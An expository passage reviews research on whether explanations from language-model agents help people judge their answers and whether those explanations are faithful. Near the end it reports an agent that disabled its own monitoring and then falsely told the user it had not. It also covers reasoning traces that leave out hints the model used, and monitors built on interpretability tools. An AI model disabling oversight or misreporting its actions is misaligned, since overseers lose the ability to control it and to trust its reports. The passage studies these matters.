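A language model can write a fluent case for almost any answer. To prepare an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 trivia questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. It produced a paragraph of supporting detail for both answers to every question. Winikoff's algorithm for BDI agents can report only the reasons in the agent's tree, but a language model has no such limit. A convincing reason from a language-model agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent is right, and premise 4 depends on whether reading the reason helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

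### Measuring appropriate reliance

Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of the agent's right answers that people accept and the share of its wrong answers that they accept. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between these shares.

Suppose a language-model agent listens to search teams' radio messages and tells the coordinator which areas the teams have finished. It makes 40 reports, of which 20 are right and 20 are wrong. When the agent gives no reasons, the coordinator accepts 12 of the right reports and 8 of the wrong ones, judging 24 of the 40 correctly. When it adds a confident explanation to every report, the coordinator accepts 16 of the right reports and 12 of the wrong ones, which is still 24 correct judgments. The explanations lead the coordinator to accept four more right reports, but also to cross four more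 unsearched areas off the list, which an evaluation that counted only the right reports would miss.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a third measure, *false trust*, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

In the example, false trust rises from 8/20, or 40%, to 12/28, or 43%. This measure gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which is useful to someone about to act on one. But it can fall even when more errors get through. If the coordinator had accepted 18 right reports and 10 wrong ones, false trust would have dropped to 36%, even though the coordinator accepted two more wrong reports than at the start. It also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If only one report in ten were wrong, the coordinator's original acceptance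 rates would give a false trust of about 7%.

People who agree with the agent may have reached the same answer by themselves, so agreement doesn't always show reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided in more than one step, typically once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice. Comparing the two answers shows who changed their mind.

All these measures judge people's reliance on the AI by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and distinguishes it from strategy-graded reliance, which concerns whether relying on the AI was reasonable given what the person could expect. Under the strategy-graded standard, a coordinator who follows an agent that is nearly always right may be acting sensibly even when the agent is wrong.

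### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues wanted to test explanations on people who could follow them but couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. They gave them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and participants judged whether it was correct. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

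There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw the answer alone. Another also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it generates before giving an answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a separate model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw one-sided explanations, with arguments that the answer was correct, and the other saw two-sided explanations, with arguments both for and against the answer.

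| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |

(The shares of correct judgments come from the paper's appendix and fit the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different figures for every condition except two-sided explanations.)

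People accepted the fewest wrong answers with two-sided explanations and the most with one-sided ones. Palod and colleagues go further in their abstract, concluding that only two-sided explanations helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while reasoning traces and one-sided explanations were persuasive but not informative.

Their own tables don't support this. False trust was highest among people who saw the answer alone, so every kind of explanation reduced it. Reasoning summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points while leaving acceptance of wrong answers practically unchanged. People who saw traces made as many correct judgments as people who saw two-sided explanations, but they accepted more of both right and wrong answers. Two-sided explanations are the better choice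 only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would for a coordinator crossing areas off a list.

The differences are also uncertain. Palod and colleagues' main statistical analysis, which accounts for differences between people and between problems, compares each condition with two-sided explanations. People who saw two-sided explanations made significantly more correct judgments than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). They also accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, 45 of 96 (46.9%) compared with 52 of 96 (54.2%), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.156). Neither summaries nor traces differed significantly from two-sided explanations in acceptance rates or correct judgments.

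Even the two significant results look fragile. In the appendix's simpler comparison, which doesn't account for variation between people and problems, both differences fall within the margin of error. The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long as the one-sided ones, because the model was allowed up to 250 words per side.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. They said that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, although a different model had written these explanations knowing only the question and the answer. For reasoning traces, the figure was 56.5%. (Whether a trace reflects what really produced the answer is a separate question, and there is evidence that it often doesn't.)

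People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. They judged answers correctly more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). A confused trace may have served as a warning. If so, tidying up a trace could remove one of the few signs a non-expert can see that an answer may be wrong.

### Whether two-sided explanations are contrastive

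Palod and colleagues call their two-sided explanations contrastive, following *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In the 2023 experiment, 80 people checked claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons." Some received a one-sided explanation from ChatGPT, and others received its arguments for and against the claim side by side.

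People who read one-sided explanations were about as accurate as people who read passages from Wikipedia (74% and 73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help. Reading arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but didn't make people more accurate than reading the passages did. One of ChatGPT's arguments against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that Neptune has 14. Newer models would rarely make such an obvious mistake, so their arguments for the wrong side may be harder to dismiss.

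Neither kind of two-sided explanation is strictly contrastive, because a contrastive explanation takes the fact as given, while these leave open whether the answer is right. For an exam problem with four options, a two-sided explanation only compares the chosen option being right (P) with it being wrong (not-P). It also addresses whether the answer is correct, whereas someone who asks an agent "why this rather than that?" usually wants to know why the agent chose it.

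An example from Palod and colleagues' appendix does include some contrastive information. The AI was asked to evaluate an integral and correctly chose π²/4 − 2. One argument against this answer was that getting −1 instead of 1 in a particular step would have given π²/4 + 2, another of the options. Here the foil is π²/4 + 2, and the sign in that step is what separates it from the AI's answer. But the other arguments mostly list mistakes that someone could make with such a problem, like forgetting a factor of one half, without showing whether the AI made any of them, so a reader who can't do the calculation learns only that it could have gone wrong.

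Two-sided explanations might make people more suspicious. That would explain why people who saw them accepted fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, than people who saw one-sided explanations. It doesn't explain the comparison with people who saw only the answer, because both groups accepted 57.3% of answers overall. If the improvement over seeing only the answer is real, people with two-sided explanations were better at choosing which answers to accept.

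Contrastive explanations can be entirely one-sided. A drone that says it is searching the bank first because the river will soon cover it, while the wood can wait, has named a foil but given no argument against its own choice. A two-sided answer might add that the only sighting near the bank was hours ago. An agent can name a foil and also concede a point in its favour, as Buçinca and colleagues' exercise adviser did. Palod and colleagues tested the effect of arguing against the AI's answer, so their results are weak evidence that naming a foil helps.

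### Persuasive explanations

If explanations work by helping people reason about an answer, making them more persuasive shouldn't matter much. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

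None of the styles significantly changed how many decisions people got right. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but the extra agreement came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations were less effective at winning agreement, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. People also took longer to decide after reading them. This resembles the invented example of the radio reports, except that here people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and twenty rounds of this feedback did not make the explanations useful.

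About 23% of people who saw either persuasive style did better than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only the prediction, though this difference was not significant.

### Sources and contradictions

An experiment that Kim and colleagues prepared with ChatGPT suggests that giving people something to check helps. Each of 308 participants answered eight trivia questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

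| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

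When the AI was wrong half the time, people did best with sources and no explanation. But real systems are usually right more often than that, and the explanations helped people accept right answers. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, adding an explanation to the sources would be worthwhile once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, though people would still accept more of its mistakes.

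Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people who clicked found the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. The links were real and mostly accurate, and false or irrelevant ones might have made wrong answers more believable.

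Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. They accepted about 73% without any explanation, so a contradiction did little more than offset the extra overreliance that explanations caused. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and because there were only three, the result may partly reflect the questions involved.

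### What the reader can check

Fok argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. This would help explain the mixed results that Raees and Papangelis found. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance succeeded in seven of the experiments they reviewed, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

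The strongest evidence that explanations can work comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with visual puzzles in which people have to find the missing picture in a pattern. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

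In a larger experiment with similar puzzles, 100 students again did much better with the AI's answer than without it, and no form of explanation significantly improved their results further. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option. However, the differences between conditions were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

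The results for verbal logic were very different. Eighty students answered ten questions of the kind used in the American law school entrance test, with an AI that was right on six. In the table, "errors corrected" means the student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one, which is harder than only rejecting it.

| What students saw | AI's right answers accepted | AI's errors corrected | Questions answered correctly |
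|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Only students who saw these explanations did better than the AI would have done alone, and they were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The evidence on corrected errors is less clear because the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, and one set is probably a copying mistake. These students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

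One reason Cohen and colleagues suggest is that the text suited the task. A reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Law school questions also need no specialist knowledge, so a careful student can find the faulty step. But the comparison can't establish this reason, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 explained the logic questions. The suggestion also doesn't explain why the experts' explanations helped so much less, since they were in words too.

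People can find a mistake when it appears in the explanation. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in a language model's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems, and presented the solutions in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. When the model set out a plan and then followed it, these figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although this was the most popular format, chosen as the favourite by 26% of participants. Each of the 50 participants judged one problem in all six formats, so the figures for each format come from at most 50 judgments. Participants could also compare a faulty version with a correct one, which someone working with an agent normally can't do.

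Palod and colleagues' results only partly fit the idea that checking matters. Participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they already knew the answer did better with the answer alone (80.0%) than with two-sided explanations (61.5%), perhaps because arguments against a right answer made them doubt themselves. But people who couldn't solve the problem at all also did better with two-sided explanations (56.7%) than with the answer alone (46.7%). Some of these groups were probably small. Current models would make very few mistakes on such problems, so the errors people still have to catch will tend to be in harder work that fewer readers can follow.

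Expertise may not help people check an AI's suggestions when the only explanation is the AI's written reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, the tutors went wrong 66.0% of the time and the crowdworkers 75.5%. The tutors also did better than the crowdworkers when the AI highlighted relevant passages, with or without written reasons. When it gave only written reasons, the two groups did not differ significantly.

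Contrastive explanations can make errors harder to spot because they leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Suppose the drone is looking for a missing walker in a red jacket, but the jacket is actually green. The drone would look for red in the wood as well, so an explanation of why it chose the bank rather than the wood would not mention the jacket. The coordinator knows the jacket is green and would notice the mistake at once in a full explanation. From the contrastive one, they learn only that the river is rising, so they confirm this by looking out of the van and let the drone carry on.

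## Whether the stated reason is the real one

A partner who looks out of the van can confirm that the river is rising, but not that this affected where the drone flew. Premise 5, that the agent's explanation is faithful, requires that it did. A faithful explanation need not be plausible. A drone that just searches areas in the order listed could truthfully say so, though most partners would think it a poor reason.

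A contrastive answer can easily be plausible but unfaithful. The bank and the wood differ in many ways, including how fast they flood, how many trees they have and where they come in the list. To justify choosing the bank, an agent needs only one real difference that favours it. The partner can check that difference but seldom sees the others, and expects a contrastive answer to leave things out. A full explanation at least commits the agent to a complete set of reasons, so leaving one out counts as an error.

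People may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people found a language model's responses with unfaithful explanations shown on their own as trustworthy as responses with genuine explanations.

### Reasons read off the program

A BDI agent's explanation can be faithful by construction. Winikoff's algorithm computes its answer from the goal-plan tree, which describes how the agent chooses, and from a record of what the agent did. If the coffee agent reports that Ann was out, her absence did rule out one of its options.

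The guarantee is weaker for preferences, because the algorithm infers them from the options that the agent passed over. Winikoff provides a separate type of node for options that the agent considers in a fixed order, and reports no preferences for those nodes. But if a programmer marks the choice between the bank and the wood as free when the underlying software takes the first available option, the drone will report a preference for the bank, even though it chose the bank only because it came first in the list.

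A faithful reason can also be factually wrong. If the river gauge is stuck on a high reading, a drone that went to the bank because of that reading will faithfully cite a flood that isn't happening.

### Reasons written as further text

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. When someone asks why it gave that answer, it writes the explanation the same way, with the question and its own answer now part of the text. This process doesn't require it to retrieve the calculation that produced the answer. The explanation may still be accurate, since the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, but its accuracy has to be tested.

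A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but the answer may also depend on things the trace omits. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Also, most users don't see the trace itself. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary.

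Agents can misreport even what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring integration while migrating a program and then falsely told the user it hadn't (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Altering the cited difference

Engineers can test a contrastive claim. If the drone chose the bank rather than the wood because the river was rising, it should favour the wood when the river is not rising and everything else is the same.

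Suppose a drone controlled by a language model has given this reason for 100 choices (the counts here are invented). Its engineers saved everything it had received before each choice, so they can replay the choices in new sessions, where its earlier answers can't influence it.

| What the engineers change | Bank | Wood | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| River steady | 40 | 42 | 18 |
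| Quarry closed | 94 | 6 | – |
| River steady and quarry closed | 44 | 56 | – |

The first row is a control. The drone's choices vary a little from run to run, so a few would have moved to the wood anyway.

In the second row, 18 choices move to the quarry. These don't refute the drone's explanation, because the quarry may already have been its second choice. Closing the quarry removes this complication, and steadying the river then raises the number of choices for the wood from 6 to 56. The river therefore seems to have made the difference in about half of the choices, although the drone cited it in all 100.

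The 44 cases where the choice is still the bank need further investigation. A farmer may also have seen the walker there, and the sighting and the river may each have been enough on their own to send the drone. Removing only the river would then change nothing, even though the river was a real reason. The engineers could check by removing only the sighting, and then removing both.

Passing the test doesn't show that the explanation is complete. Suppose the bank and the wood are both marked urgent, and the drone always goes to the first urgent place on its list. If the river were steady, the bank would lose its urgent mark and the drone would go to the wood, as predicted. But reversing the list would also send it to the wood. A partner who has heard only about the river will wrongly expect the drone to compare how urgent the two places are.

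The details of the altered situation also have to be consistent with each other. If the gauge shows a steady river but the camera shows water over the path, we learn little from the drone's response about how it handles ordinary searches. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that one earlier method of altering cases produced breast cancer cases with medically inconsistent details. The test also needs saved inputs or a good simulator, since nobody can repeat a real search with different river conditions.

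### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Researchers have also asked models to supply the altered situation themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven language models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, so there was no third outcome to consider.

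The researchers tested each model on every combination of facts, 1,920 of them in the income task, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that it would give the other answer, and tested the altered case in a new session.

| What the researchers asked for | Altered case changed the answer (income task) | Model found the smallest sufficient change (all three tasks) |
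|---|---|---|
| Any change | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| The smallest change | 36.3% | 14.9% |

When the models could make any change, they usually made one far larger than necessary. When asked to alter a house so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house the task allowed (four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. Such a house would change the prediction, but it doesn't show what kept the original below that price. When the models had to make the smallest change that would alter their answer, they usually changed too little.

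When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed explanations failed in every version, so unstable predictions don't account for these failures. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. But more capable models did not clearly do better than weaker ones in this experiment, and neither did models that reasoned at length before answering.

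*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that model size had a strong effect within two families of openly available models. Ten models tried to reverse their own judgments by editing film reviews and short texts paired with a statement that might follow from them. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4.2% of the time and the largest 89.3%. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but the researchers did not establish whether smaller edits would have been enough.

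Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models first list the words responsible for a judgment and then change only those. In 15 of 20 comparisons, the resulting edits matched the words people had marked as relevant better than edits from the other two ways of asking. The method was less reliable at reversing the models' judgments. The paper says it lowered faithfulness, but the figures are mixed. Compared with a plain request, it reversed judgments more often in 11 cases and less often in 9, including both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. A model's explanation can therefore look more like a person's reasoning without becoming a better guide to what the model does.

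### Predicting what the model will do next

A faithful explanation should also help people predict the model's choices in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two facts. Five other language models saw the first case and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

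gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

The researchers also compared these explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. If self-explanations were only plausible, the other models' explanations should have helped just as much, since any model can write a plausible case for an answer. This result is the best evidence here that a language model's self-explanations contain some real information about how it decides.

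However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The river test removes the cited reason to see whether the choice changes. Here the cited reason stayed the same, but the choice changed with the genders, which the explanation hadn't mentioned.

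Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answer in a second case, though the benefit depended on how that case was constructed. The explanations worked partly by correcting a tendency to assume that the model would repeat its first answer.

These results are more encouraging than those from asking models what would have changed their answer, but the two are compatible. A model may be able to identify age as a factor in its prediction but not how many years' difference would reverse it. A coordinator could then use a drone's explanation to anticipate roughly what it will do, but shouldn't rely on its claim that it would have gone to the wood if the river had been ten centimetres lower.

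### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine the calculations that favour one output over another instead of relying on the model's own account. A language model scores every possible next word, so "why the bank rather than the wood?" becomes a question about why two scores differ. In this invented example, each score is a sum of influences.

| Influence | Score for "bank" | Score for "wood" | Difference |
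|---|---|---|---|
| Both places are in the search area | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The river is rising | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| A jogger saw the walker near the wood | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |

The search area has the largest influence on the score for "bank", but it drops out of the comparison because it supports both words equally. Alon Jacovi and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers in 2021, isolating the part of a model's internal representation that separates two labels. In 2022, Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig introduced a method for language models that estimates how much each input word favours one next word over another. Influences in real networks do not simply add up, so researchers need to check such estimates by changing something inside the model.

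Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, made such a change in a preliminary study of why a model picks a wrong answer rather than the right one. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests, which drew the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that pattern raised accuracy to 93%. This applies the river test inside the model, and the choice moved to the foil as predicted.

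Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe this activity and another to reconstruct it from the description alone. Omitting something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. Training doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and some descriptions include plainly false details, such as a king who doesn't appear in the original text.

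The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, converted the edit back into internal activity and added it to the model. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The description had therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

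Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents midway through its calculations. The tool isn't contrastive, and finding the river among those concepts would not show that the river determined the drone's choice.

Such tools are becoming more important because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already bases monitors of its working systems on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
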